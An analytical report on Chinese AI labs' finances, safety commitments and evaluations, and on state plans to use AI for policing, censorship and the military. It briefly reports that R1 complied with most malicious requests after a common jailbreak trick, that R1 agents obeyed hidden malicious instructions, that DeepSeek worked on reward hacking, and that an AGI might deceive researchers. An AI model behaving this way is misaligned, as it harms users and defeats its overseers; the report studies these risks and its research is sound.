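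DeepSeek still makes money because many users would rather pay for its service than run a huge model themselves. DeepSeek calculated that its R1 model brought in about $562,000 on an average day in early 2025, at a profit margin of 545%, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. By July 2026 DeepSeek's annualised revenue had passed $400 million, according to Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026) of The Information. Liang said selling access takes only a few people, with no sales team or customer service.

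### Why this may stop

The weak point is the cost of training. A lab recovers that cost from its profit on each token it sells:

tokens needed to break even = training cost ÷ profit per token

In a hypothetical example, a lab spends $100 million training a model and earns 50 cents for every million tokens it sells. It must sell 200 trillion tokens to break even, and 4,000 trillion if the next model costs $2 billion. Releasing the weights makes breaking even harder, because other companies can run the same model and charge less, which lowers the price and takes away the lab's customers.

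Liang partly concedes this. He said that open source doesn't hurt DeepSeek as long as it wants only a reasonable profit, but that it would hurt a company that wanted a hundredfold return. But DeepSeek's need for money is growing. Until spring 2026, Liang funded the company himself. Then Anthropic's Mythos model "spooked" it into looking for outside investors, according to Yang and colleagues, who also report that it may list its shares in Shanghai in 2027. Fortune (2026) reported that its backers now include Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the national AI fund. Some of these investors will eventually want more than a reasonable profit.

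Efficiency has kept costs down so far. Zhang claimed at Davos that Moonshot had built comparable models with 1% of the leading labs' resources. That is probably an exaggeration, since Epoch AI estimated an 18-fold gap in training compute for DeepSeek. But Liang believes that larger models are better, and said that a lack of chips is the only reason DeepSeek's aren't larger. More efficient training may therefore lead to bigger models rather than cheaper ones.

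Some labs have already become less open. Alibaba keeps certain models closed, which lab leaders in Shanghai described as a business decision. By late October, Moonshot was running Kimi K3.1 Pro but had not published its weights. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) had warned ten months earlier that the commercial strategies behind open weights might not last and that state support was not guaranteed to continue.

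DeepSeek has made the strongest promise to stay open. Liang said the company publishes the same model it runs for customers and doesn't hold back a better one. This leaves a gap that matters for AGI, because a lab could keep the promise while its researchers used a much stronger model that no customer had seen.

### Safety promises

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, signed safety commitments through a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to test their models for dangers, protect them from theft, be more open about risks and support safety research. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported these commitments. The commitments include no thresholds for stopping work and no penalties for breaking them.

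At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Z.ai joined Western labs in agreeing to publish a framework for severe risks by February 2025. Such a framework describes which dangerous abilities a lab will test for and what it will do if it finds them. At least 12 companies had one by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). In June 2026 Z.ai still hadn't published one, and neither had Alibaba or DeepSeek.

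In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework that any Chinese lab could have adopted. It covers dangers such as hacking, biological weapons, mass persuasion and loss of control. "Yellow lines" mark early warnings, at which a developer should add safeguards, and "red lines" mark abilities that should make it suspend development or deployment. The framework is not binding, and if the Shanghai AI Laboratory applied it to other labs, it would be judging competitors.

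Lab staff told Graylin and colleagues in July that they treated safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority, and that they found the existing rules burdensome. Several added that labs short of computing power are more likely to cut corners, and that if the United States cared about safety, it would sell China more chips. They want the chips, so they would say this whether or not it was true. It is still plausible that the labs skimp on testing, because serious safety tests use the same scarce hardware as research.

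ChinaTalk observed that the dangers of AGI never came up in Liang's four hours with investors. A founder seeking money has little reason to mention them, but none of the investors did either.

### What outsiders have found

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gives the widest comparison. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. DeepSeek failed, along with the American company xAI and France's Mistral. Z.ai and Alibaba passed but finished behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The reviewers thought the Chinese companies' ratings mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own efforts, and called complete reliance on government guidance "complete passivity" in the face of extreme risks.

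The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, so its index favours companies that publish plans for catastrophes. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't answer the institute's survey, so any unpublished safety work would have earned them little credit. But the panel included Yi Zeng, who runs a safety institute in Beijing, and it didn't criticise only Chinese companies. No company got more than a C- for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The leading American labs had also weakened or dropped their promises to pause when a model became too dangerous.

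Chinese labs publish some safety results. In its September 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, similar to that of a 2024 OpenAI model. The index's reviewers credited Alibaba with being more open than its peers about misaligned behaviour in its models. Results on dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, are harder to find. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes how DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models within weeks of a Western lab's model of similar ability, without presenting comparable evaluations.

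CAISI filled in some of the gaps in September 2025, when it found that a version of R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests if testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. CAISI's later tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 mainly measured ability. CAISI's stake in the result matters less here, because the weights are public and anyone with enough chips can repeat its tests.

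A Chinese state-affiliated think tank also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against hacking, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The same think tank gave loss of control over AGI a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body, runs yearly safety assessments. Companies are invited to register for them, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The academy is under the industry ministry, whose job is to help the industry grow.

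Concordia AI follows this most closely, and published a new edition of its *State of AI Safety in China* report on 14 July 2026. In May 2026, its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. These warnings deserve some weight because Concordia needs good relations with Chinese labs and officials, and so has a reason to be tactful.

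The labs also seem to have become more careful since the summer. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, Moonshot restricted the use of Kimi for offensive hacking, and ByteDance set up a new safety department. DeepSeek worked on reducing "reward hacking", in which an agent scores well without doing the task. These steps came after the index's cut-off date, so the July grades may now be slightly too harsh. Staged release matters most for open weights, because a lab can block hackers from its own service but can't stop them from removing the safeguards once it has published the weights.

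### Distillation

American labs say that part of China's progress came from training on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in early 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude and train on them. Both accusers have a commercial interest in these claims, which are hard to check because the accusers hold most of the evidence.

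DeepSeek replied to part of this in its *Nature* paper, saying that it had not deliberately trained the model behind R1 on OpenAI's output, but that the web pages it collected contained text written by OpenAI's models. Defenders of the Chinese labs add that distillation is standard and that American companies trained on other people's work without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books.

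Liang's remarks help to explain why distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is tempting. He said that expert-written training data costs as much in China as in America, that DeepSeek can't afford it on the American scale, and that about half of its core researchers were labelling data. Distillation is a cheap substitute. But DeepSeek would have little reason to have its core researchers label data if it could copy everything it needed, so distillation probably explains only part of its progress.

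Distillation works best for a lab that is behind. A Chinese lab that built AGI first would have no better model to learn from, and would have to worry about rivals distilling its own. It would have reason to limit access to the model, watch for suspicious customers and hide the model's reasoning, as American labs now do.

### The first months with AGI

A lab free to choose would probably use its AGI for its own research first. Liang said that the first goal of DeepSeek's next model is to be useful to DeepSeek, because that is the fastest way to reach AGI. The same argument would apply to building whatever comes after AGI. Wu's hopes for self-improving superintelligence also suggest that labs would use AGI this way.

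The shortage of chips would make it harder for a lab to use an AGI both to serve customers and to do research. Huawei has reportedly allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips. If one running instance of an AGI needed 64 of them, which is only a guess, the whole allocation would support 250 instances. Each could work on many tasks at once, but any instance serving customers would be unavailable for research.

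The lab would still start selling access soon, perhaps within weeks. Z.ai and MiniMax have public shareholders, Alibaba has data centres to pay for, and DeepSeek may soon be listed too. Liang told investors that if progress stopped, DeepSeek could support itself by selling access to its models. The price would probably be high at first, as it was for V4, because that is the simplest way to ration a scarce service.

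The lab would probably test the system only briefly, to check that it worked, met the content rules and wasn't an obvious help to hackers. It might open access in stages, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. It is unlikely to choose to delay release by many months, since these labs have published no threshold at which they would stop, and a rival might be close behind. Liang described hallucination in his models as a product problem that DeepSeek would fix in time but didn't consider a priority. He would worry much more about an AGI that deceived his researchers, because it would be useless for the work he most wants done.

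The hardest choice to predict is whether each lab would publish its AGI's weights. Alibaba would probably sell access through its cloud and keep the weights private. Moonshot and Z.ai would more likely sell access first and decide about the weights later. DeepSeek is the most likely to publish them, because its founder has made his reputation and his ability to keep staff depend on openness.

Even DeepSeek's decision to publish an AGI would depend largely on whether anyone else had one. If American labs were already selling their own, DeepSeek would lose little by publishing and could win users all over the world. If DeepSeek had the only one, publishing it would help its rivals more than itself. American companies have far more chips, so they could run many more copies of the AGI and use them to build the next model sooner. Liang could avoid this without abandoning his principles by publishing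 the first AGI only after DeepSeek had a stronger successor for its own research.

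## How AI is used for policing and censorship in China

China's party-state is already far ahead of its domestic opponents in AI. Its police and censors have used AI for over a decade, and their record is some of the best evidence of how the country's leaders would use a much stronger system at home.

### Facial recognition and protest

The most careful measurements concern facial recognition. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked in *AI-tocracy* whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy the technology, whether the technology then reduces unrest, and how the contracts affect the firms that win them. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats from a database of world news for 2014 to 2020. They matched these by place and date with government purchasing contracts and with the software records of 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms.

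When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and its surrounding counties) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity normally varies, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had barely increased beforehand, so the police were probably reacting to the unrest.

But unrest and police spending might both rise for some other reason, such as rapid growth in a city. To account for this, the economists used local weather, since a thunderstorm can keep people off the streets but gives police no reason to buy software. They used each prefecture's weather to predict whether it would have unrest, especially on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. When they counted only the unrest that weather could explain, the effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

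They also used the weather to test whether the technology works. Police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison of places with and without it would be misleading. Instead, the economists checked whether weather that favours protest leads to less unrest where police already own more of the technology. In their main estimate, with everything measured in standard deviations from the average:

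effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest ≈ 0.92 − 0.23 × police stock of facial recognition

In a prefecture one standard deviation above the average, the effect was therefore 0.69, about a quarter smaller than in the average prefecture. A similar increase in both facial recognition and cameras cut the effect by about half, while an increase in cameras alone made no clear difference.

This is the least certain result in the study. Two of the four versions of the estimate miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The technology also wasn't randomly assigned to police forces, so well-equipped forces may have done something else that discouraged protest. The economists tested several other explanations and found no clear effect from AI bought by non-police bodies, from past unrest or from local leaders' hopes of promotion. Facial recognition probably suppresses some protest,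 but it's hard to say how much, and a count of protests can't show whether people were any less angry.

Firms that won police contracts also benefited. In the two years after its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a firm produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, roughly half of them for commercial customers. Such firms were also about three times as likely to begin exporting as firms with other government contracts in similar areas. Police contracts bring firms money and sometimes huge amounts of data. One police department in Heilongjiang province, for example, ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

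This mutual benefit might not carry over to AGI. Police have the photographs that facial-recognition firms need, but they have little of the chips or broad training data that an AGI developer needs. Beraja and colleagues also caution that China's political stability doesn't rest mainly on AI, and that its progress in AI doesn't come mainly from repression.

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found that China exports far more surveillance AI than other countries do. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to buy it, and more likely to buy it from China, especially after unrest at home. In an earlier version, the economists found no such pattern in American AI exports or in other advanced Chinese exports. The purchases coincide with a wider decline in the buyers' institutions but may not cause it, since a government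 already cracking down would want these tools anyway. If China sold access to an AGI, some of its keenest customers would probably want it for their police without any persuasion from Beijing.

### What chatbots may say

A chatbot is harder to censor than a newspaper because it writes sentences that no editor has approved. China's August 2023 rules therefore require companies to make generative AI uphold "core socialist values", the party's official list of 12 values such as patriotism and harmony. Companies must also prevent content that incites subversion or harms the national image.

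The standards committee TC260 has turned these duties into numbers. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party’s AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describe its standard of 2025. Before release, a developer should do the following:

- Exclude any source of training data if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "undesirable", then check at least 4,000 items by hand, of which 96% must pass.
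- Write at least 2,000 test questions that cover 31 kinds of risk, from terrorism to violations of core socialist values.
- Put 1,000 of these questions to the model at random and get acceptable answers to at least 90%.
- Show that the model refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and less than 5% of those it should answer.

The limit on unnecessary refusals stops a lab from passing the test with a model that refuses everything. Officials want a useful chatbot that avoids certain subjects. Those subjects include ordinary politics. For example, a set of test questions published to accompany the standard classifies "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values.

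A model can meet the standard while still answering one in 20 forbidden questions. At a million such questions a day, that would be 50,000 answers. Companies therefore add filters around the model and keep adjusting them. Chinese engineers compared the work to Whac-a-Mole, because users keep inventing new euphemisms.

Several earlier studies found that Chinese models refuse to answer written political questions or give distorted answers. Ryan and colleagues ran tests with images. They collected 160 pictures on 12 sensitive topics, including the Tiananmen Square massacre, the Hong Kong protests and Falun Gong (a banned spiritual movement), and added some harmless ones for comparison. They asked four Chinese models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to explain each picture in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They ran every test three times.

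How often the models refused depended heavily on who was running them. Alibaba's Qwen answered fewer than 30% of the sensitive prompts through the company's own international service. Through an American host, the same model answered 98% in English, 80% in simplified Chinese and 65% in traditional Chinese. Z.ai's GLM would not describe any picture of party leaders through the company's own service, but answered almost everything through an American host. Most of the censorship was therefore in the companies' filters, although Qwen's refusals in Chinese suggest that developers had trained some of it into the model's weights.

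Alibaba's filters were also crude. They blocked some pictures of protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter marches in the United States.

Other models gave slanted answers instead of refusing. Baidu's Ernie almost never refused. When shown a Falun Gong protest in London, it mentioned the Chinese government's persecution of the group if prompted in English, but warned the user to resist "cults" if prompted in simplified Chinese. Slanted answers may be more effective censorship than refusals, because a user who gets a refusal knows that something is missing.

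The test has limits. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments, paid for the report, and the researchers chose the keywords that counted as slant. GPT-5 was often cautious too. DeepSeek's model was small, so it may have left out some facts because it didn't know them. The researchers couldn't use servers inside China, where filtering is probably stricter, and none of the models is newer than 2025. But the large difference between hosts is hard to explain except by censorship, since they ran the same weights on the same pictures.

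If filters outside the model do most of the censoring, the state can control what a Chinese AGI tells people only while they use it through a supervised company. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware could avoid the filters. Few individuals could afford to run an AGI, but universities and private firms could. Censors would therefore have their own reason to oppose open weights, in addition to the commerce ministry's worries about exports.

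### Police, courts and prisons

Chinese cities began combining their cameras and databases into "city brains" before modern chatbots existed. The one in Pudong, a district of Shanghai, reportedly had at least 290,000 cameras by 2021. Local officials ordered software from Baidu to detect crowds as they formed and raise an alarm. The police ministry's newspaper reported in 2020 that Hangzhou's system had recognised a fugitive in the street and that officers had arrested him within 17 minutes. Hangzhou connected its system to DeepSeek's R1 model in February 2025, and many police departments announced similar steps that year.

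Such announcements should be read with caution. Ryan and colleagues rely largely on purchasing documents, state media and vendors' advertising, which are good evidence of what officials want and pay for, but not of how well the systems work. They judge that city brains are still at an early stage of using generative AI. Officials have plenty of footage, but they struggle to combine it with other records and act on it in time.

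OpenAI's reports on misuse of its models suggest that people have tried to use them to develop surveillance tools for Chinese authorities. In February 2025, OpenAI said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to work on code and sales material for a tool that would scan social media for protests in the West and report on them to Chinese security services. In October, it described users with apparent links to Chinese government bodies who asked for proposals for monitoring systems, including one to track the travel of Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim minority from Xinjiang. These requests show what people hoped to build or sell, but not whether any police force used it.

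AI already puts pressure on human judgement in the courts. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court told all courts to develop AI systems by 2025, but said AI would only assist and never make rulings. Shanghai's prosecutors use a system that reviews evidence and recommends sentences. A prosecutor who wants to drop a case when the system recommends charges must explain why and send a form to a superior. The prosecutor still decides, but agreeing with the system takes less effort.

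Another Shanghai system, built by the voice-recognition company iFlytek, helps officials decide whether to arrest or release a suspect. It draws on more than 50 factors, including the suspect's job, assets and credit history. Two academics who had access to it found that prosecutors told defendants the result but not how the system had reached it. In Xinjiang, police had to follow the output of an early surveillance platform without question, even though it wrongly classed some people as "high risk". So officials have been willing to rely on AI before it was reliable, at least when the people harmed by its mistakes had no power to object.

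### Who still does the work

Software now does much of China's online censorship. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance must police their own platforms, and they sell their tools to smaller companies with the same duty. The systems scan posts and delete banned material within seconds. But Ryan and colleagues found from more than 100 job advertisements for content reviewers that companies still employ people to check doubtful cases. Humans are better at recognising satire, coded language and sudden changes in what is politically sensitive. They also review posts in Uyghur and Tibetan, which commercial models handle badly. Because there is little profit in these languages, the state is paying for models that can monitor them.

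An AGI, by definition, could do this work as well as a skilled reviewer. Suppose someone posts a joke that is really a call to meet in a certain square on Sunday. At present, the response goes roughly like this:

1. A filter misses the joke, and a reviewer may notice it hours later.
2. The platform deletes it and gives the account details to the police.
3. Officers read the person's messages, look up friends and travel records, and judge who is organising the meeting.
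4. A superior decides whether to ignore, warn or detain them.
5. A local official or police officer knocks on the door.

AGI could carry out the first three steps within minutes, in every language, for every suspicious post instead of a few, and write the superior a recommendation for the fourth. It could also replace some visits with polite, well-informed and slightly menacing phone calls or messages. Informants would matter less, because an AGI could join private chat groups under thousands of invented identities. Only arrests and searches would still need people, until robots could do them.

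China's shortage of chips would limit this less than most other uses. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it reads. If an AGI had 50 billion active parameters and read 1,000 tokens a day from each of a billion people, it would need:

10⁹ × 1,000 × 2 × (5 × 10¹⁰) = 10²³ operations a day

About 1,200 chips could do this if each managed 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. If the AGI wrote ten tokens of reasoning for every token it read, it would need about 13,000 chips. A larger model or weaker Chinese chips could raise these figures several times, but the police could lower them by using a simple filter first. Video would take far more computing power. At 100 tokens per second of footage, processing the video from Pudong's 290,000 cameras alone would take 2,900 chips, so the police would probably keep ordinary facial recognition for the cameras and show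 the AGI only the important clips.

### The loss of a human check

Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. AGI could replace the desk workers too.

The people who carry out repression cost money, but they also limit how far it goes, because they get tired, take bribes, feel sorry for people and leak documents. In 2019, *The New York Times* reported on internal party papers from Xinjiang leaked by a member of the Chinese political establishment. The papers described Wang Yongzhi, a county leader who had quietly released more than 7,000 people from detention camps because he thought the policy would hurt the economy and his career. The party removed and prosecuted him. An AGI that followed orders would have kept those people detained and would not have leaked the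 papers.

This check is weak. The camps continued without Wang, and individual refusals rarely stop a policy that the leadership cares about. Refusals matter more when many officials refuse at once, which can happen when an order is shocking or the government looks likely to fall. A ruler who needed 10,000 loyal technicians would be safer from mass refusal than one who needed 2 million police officers and hundreds of thousands of censors and informants. This may be AGI's most lasting effect on Chinese politics, because a later generation that wanted change would find fewer people inside the system able to help.

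AGI could also help Beijing watch its own officials. Local officials often hide bad news, and the central government learns about it from protests, petitions and investigative reports. An AGI with access to local records could find missing money or faked pollution figures. National leaders would then have less need to tolerate public complaints as a source of information, though they might also respond to problems sooner. Local officials would have good reason to deny the system access to their records.

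### What could hold it back

China's existing surveillance systems are patchy. The protests against Covid lockdowns in late 2022 spread to many cities despite the cameras, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Surveillance was more useful afterwards, when police used it to trace and visit even some protesters who had covered their faces. AGI would make these systems less patchy because it could write software to connect incompatible databases, but it couldn't make rival agencies share them.

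Money also limits surveillance, because police buy most of these systems from local budgets and many local governments are deep in debt. AGI would make each investigation cheaper, but cities would still have to pay for cameras, networks and computing time. They may also hesitate to dismiss staff when the State Council wants them to protect employment. A city might therefore keep its officers and watch many more people on the same police budget.

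Privacy law would restrain the police less than it restrains companies. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 gives people rights against companies, and a court in Hangzhou made a wildlife park delete a visitor's facial data. But the law permits cameras and the identification of people in public places for public security.

Public anger has sometimes led to officials being punished for misusing surveillance technology. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou tried to stop protests over frozen bank deposits by turning more than 1,300 people's health codes red in the city's Covid app, which restricted their travel. After an outcry, the city punished five officials. People could tell that the app was being misused because they saw the red code on their phones and knew they weren't ill. It would be much harder to complain about an AGI that delayed someone's train ticket or hid a post from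 other users, because the victim might never know.

AGI could also strengthen the party's critics. A system that explains law, history and economics as well as a good teacher does might help citizens organise, or at least see through propaganda. Censors would find it hard to prevent this by removing sensitive facts from the system's training data. A model needs information about what happened at Tiananmen to catch a veiled reference to it, and a general system could infer much of what was removed from the data that remained. The party would probably keep at least two versions, a fully informed one for the security services and a heavily filtered one for the public. People would try to trick the public version, as they do now, and the security services would use the informed version to monitor those attempts.

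Leaders would worry more about an AGI that stopped obeying them. A system with access to every official's messages would be dangerous if it malfunctioned, if hackers stole it, or if one faction used it against another. Leaders are already familiar with the danger from factions. Zhou Yongkang, who ran China's security services until 2012, later went to prison for life for corruption and leaking state secrets, and many observers thought his fall was partly meant to reduce the power he had built up. The party's conduct so far suggests that it would still use AGI, but under tight control. It has adopted each new surveillance technology while tightening its grip on the companies that supply it. Some people argue instead that fear of losing control would make the party avoid AGI altogether.

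### How far the record predicts the future

Judging by its record, China would almost certainly use AGI for policing and censorship, probably within months, because the laws, contracts, data and suppliers already exist. It would matter little whether China developed AGI first or at the same time as a rival, since the targets would be Chinese citizens. A close race might delay uses that need more computing power, such as analysing video, if leaders gave the chips to research or the armed forces. Reading text would need little enough computing power to go ahead anyway.

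China's past use of AI is a weaker guide to how far its leaders would go in replacing people. Facial recognition helped officers find suspects, but officers still decided what to do next. No government has had a system that could run most of an investigation itself. China's courts still require a person to make the ruling, and the party wants someone it can hold responsible for important decisions. Censorship would therefore probably be the first to become almost fully automated, followed by police intelligence work. Judges and prosecutors would keep their formal powers for longer, though more of them might simply sign what the AGI had written.

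Leaders would be slowest to automate control over the party itself. They would want an AGI to investigate their subordinates, but each would fear what it might find out about him. Xi or a successor would probably keep the most powerful version under his own office and give the police, the censors and the party's anti-corruption investigators separate systems with limited access, so that no security chief could use a single system to watch everyone.

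## How the armed forces and intelligence services plan to use AI

The armed forces would want a Chinese AGI as quickly as the police would, and they have left a detailed public record of what they hope to get from AI. Xi has told the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to become a "world-class" military by mid-century, and in 2020 he described three overlapping stages towards that goal. Mechanisation gives the PLA modern weapons in large numbers, informatisation connects weapons and sensors through networks, and intelligentisation (智能化) uses AI to sort the data from those networks and help commanders act on it.

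The PLA uses the term "intelligentised warfare" for the kind of war that the third stage should make possible. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, noted that the PLA had published no official guidance on the concept and had deliberately kept its definitions vague. Outsiders therefore infer the concept's meaning from military newspapers, technical journals and purchasing records.

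### A faster kill chain

Researchers at the American think tank RAND reviewed more than 100 articles from military newspapers and 16 journals, published between January 2024 and July 2025. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, found that most of this work concerned the "kill chain" (杀伤链), the series of steps between noticing a target and destroying it. In an attack on a warship, the chain would go roughly like this:

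1. Satellites, drones or radar detect an object at sea.
2. Software combines the data and identifies the ship.
3. Sensors follow it while analysts judge what it is about to do.
4. A commander chooses a weapon and gives the order.
5. The missile homes in on the ship, and a drone or satellite checks the damage.

Chinese researchers are working on AI for every step. Two writers from an air-defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, imagined a system similar to a ride-hailing app. Commanders would issue a live list of targets, and software would assign each one to the ship, aircraft or battery best placed to hit it.

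Drone swarms are another frequent subject. In January 2026, state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology had tested software that lets one person control more than 200 drones, which divide the tasks among themselves. Wang and colleagues found many reports of AI in military warehouses and supply systems. The Chinese publications offered only concepts for faster battlefield decisions and cooperating machines, with no sign of working systems in the field.

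The RAND researchers also thought that automating commanders' decisions would require a "step change" in the quality of AI. Today's systems can identify a ship, but they lack a reliable model of how the world works and perform poorly in confusing situations. AGI would probably be that step change, since it could do most of the mental work of a skilled officer.

The Chinese military has grown more enthusiastic about AI since the articles in the RAND review came out. In *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*, Liu describes a commentary that *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper, published in 2026 after the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. The commentary said AI-driven warfare had reached a "turning point" and urged the PLA to move faster.

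### Officers who write about AGI

Few Chinese military authors discuss AGI directly. The best example is Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), a full-page article in *PLA Daily* in January 2025. Both authors belong to the National Defense University, which trains the PLA's most senior commanders. Hu Xiaofeng was a major general and designed the PLA's first large computer war-gaming system. The article spells out the ambiguous Chinese term for AGI once and then uses the English letters "AGI", which the editor's note defines as human-level intelligence.

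Rong and Hu think AGI would do more than improve existing weapons, and that its largest effect would come from speeding up science. They also doubt that better information would prevent wars, because AGI is opaque and nobody has experience with it, which would create a new kind of uncertainty. Its accurate forecasts might also make leaders overconfident. They argue that if AGI favoured the attacker, striking first would be the best defence.

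Rong and Hu then ask whether AGI could become the ultimate deterrent. They argue that it would deter an enemy much less if humans had to approve every shot, but that letting it fire on its own would hand decisions about life and death to a machine. They want humans to stay in control, and they end by telling readers to learn to work with AGI and to guard against a surprise attack by an enemy that has it.

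*PLA Daily* is the newspaper of the Central Military Commission. Its editors check articles against the party's positions, and they let officers describe AGI as powerful, dangerous and possibly uncontrollable. But the article appeared on page seven, in a section for debate, and contains more questions than answers. Its English translator found no follow-up, and noted that later military writing was about practical matters such as deploying DeepSeek. The article shows what some senior military thinkers had considered by early 2025, but doesn't show that the PLA has a doctrine for AGI.

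In RAND's study, Wang and colleagues found little in Chinese military writing about uncontrolled AI or the risk that AI would escalate a war. But Rong and Hu discussed both during the same period. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, also found warnings about malfunctions, loss of control and unintended escalation among some 370 *PLA Daily* articles from 2023. RAND probably found less because most of the journals it reviewed publish engineering research, and engineers writing about topics such as radar have little reason to discuss the causes of war.

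Civilian planners would at first see AGI as a better tool for the economy, but some officers would see it as a weapon that an enemy could use first and would press for secrecy and speed.

### What the armed forces buy

Purchasing records show which of these ideas the PLA spends money on. In its first large study, CSET examined 343 AI contracts from a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020. Command systems and targeting software were the least common of the seven types of purchase, and most of them seemed to support human decisions rather than replace them.

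By 2023 the PLA was asking for much more. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, drew on more than 9,000 AI-related tenders, or public invitations to bid, from 2023 and 2024. The requests included:

- Software that reads news, social media and business data to predict unrest and political tension abroad, and to help commanders plan a response.
- A system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.
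- Many tools for finding submarines from sonar data, and for predicting the water temperatures that affect how sound travels.
- Programs that work out the orbits and likely abilities of foreign satellites.
- An "intelligent deepfake system" with a library of faces, voices and text in at least ten languages, and portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet.

The PLA's interest in submarines and satellites suggests that it wants AI mainly to offset American strengths. Most of the tenders involved small sums, and many set deadlines of three to six months, so the buyers were probably testing prototypes. The researchers found no major weapons systems in the tenders, but secret projects would not appear in public tenders. The researchers also couldn't tell which products worked or whether units used them.

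According to The Decoder, the CSET researchers think Beijing is experimenting with the AI it has rather than waiting for a breakthrough, and expects small gains to add up. The tenders fit this view. China's armed forces would therefore have practice in trying out new software when AGI arrived, but no plan built around it. The American military is doing much the same. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Pentagon planned to give all its staff access to xAI's Grok models from early 2026.

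The PLA also has experience buying from private companies. CSET studied 2,857 AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and found 1,560 winners. Of the 338 that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters reported no state ownership. These private firms won 764 contracts in total, more than either state companies or research institutions. However, most were small suppliers, averaging about three contracts each, and 11 of the 15 largest winners were state companies or institutions with close ties to the defence industry.

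Some of the tenders asked for DeepSeek's models. Reuters also reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the PLA had adapted Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, into a military chatbot. Open models suit an army because it can run them on a closed network and keep its data private. The developer doesn't have to cooperate or even know about it, so the tenders don't prove that DeepSeek works for the PLA.

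If a Chinese lab built AGI and kept its weights closed, the PLA could no longer download the best Chinese model. It would have to get a copy from the lab through a contract or an order, and would probably also want the lab's engineers to help adapt it. Closing the weights could therefore tie the lab more closely to the armed forces than open release did.

### Doubts about machines, data and officers

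Chinese specialists are less confident about military AI than the slogans suggest. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on the subject from 2020 to 2022 and found 59 that discussed obstacles. Of those, 20 were by people in the PLA or its academies and 16 by engineers and researchers in the defence industry. The specialists worried that AI systems were not trustworthy enough for war and might kill civilians, fire on Chinese troops or escalate a conflict. They also complained about weak networks, poor sensors, and a lack of robust standards and testing.

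These articles predate ChatGPT's wider influence, and their writers may not have known about secret work. But criticising the PLA in print can damage a Chinese expert's career, so the complaints deserve some weight.

Data is a particular problem because the PLA hasn't fought a major war since 1979. Researchers in the RAND review wrote that they lacked real data on air combat and underwater conditions, and proposed filling the gaps with simulations. AGI would help because it could learn a task from fewer examples, but it couldn't recognise the sound of a new American submarine that no Chinese sensor had recorded.

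False reports from the PLA's own units are harder to deal with. Lim (2026) argues in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that Xi's purges give officers a reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and that software trained on their reports would repeat the exaggerations. New disciplinary rules at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results", so the leadership evidently knows this happens. Lim searched about 57,000 *PLA Daily* articles and found none that connected the purges to bad data for AI. He accepts that the newspaper's writers may understand the connection but be unable to print it. The problem mainly affects systems that advise commanders, because sonar and targeting systems learn from sensor data rather than reports.

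The purges have also removed many of the people AI would advise. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two members of the Central Military Commission with substantial operational experience. By August only Xi and a career discipline inspector remained on the seven-seat commission.

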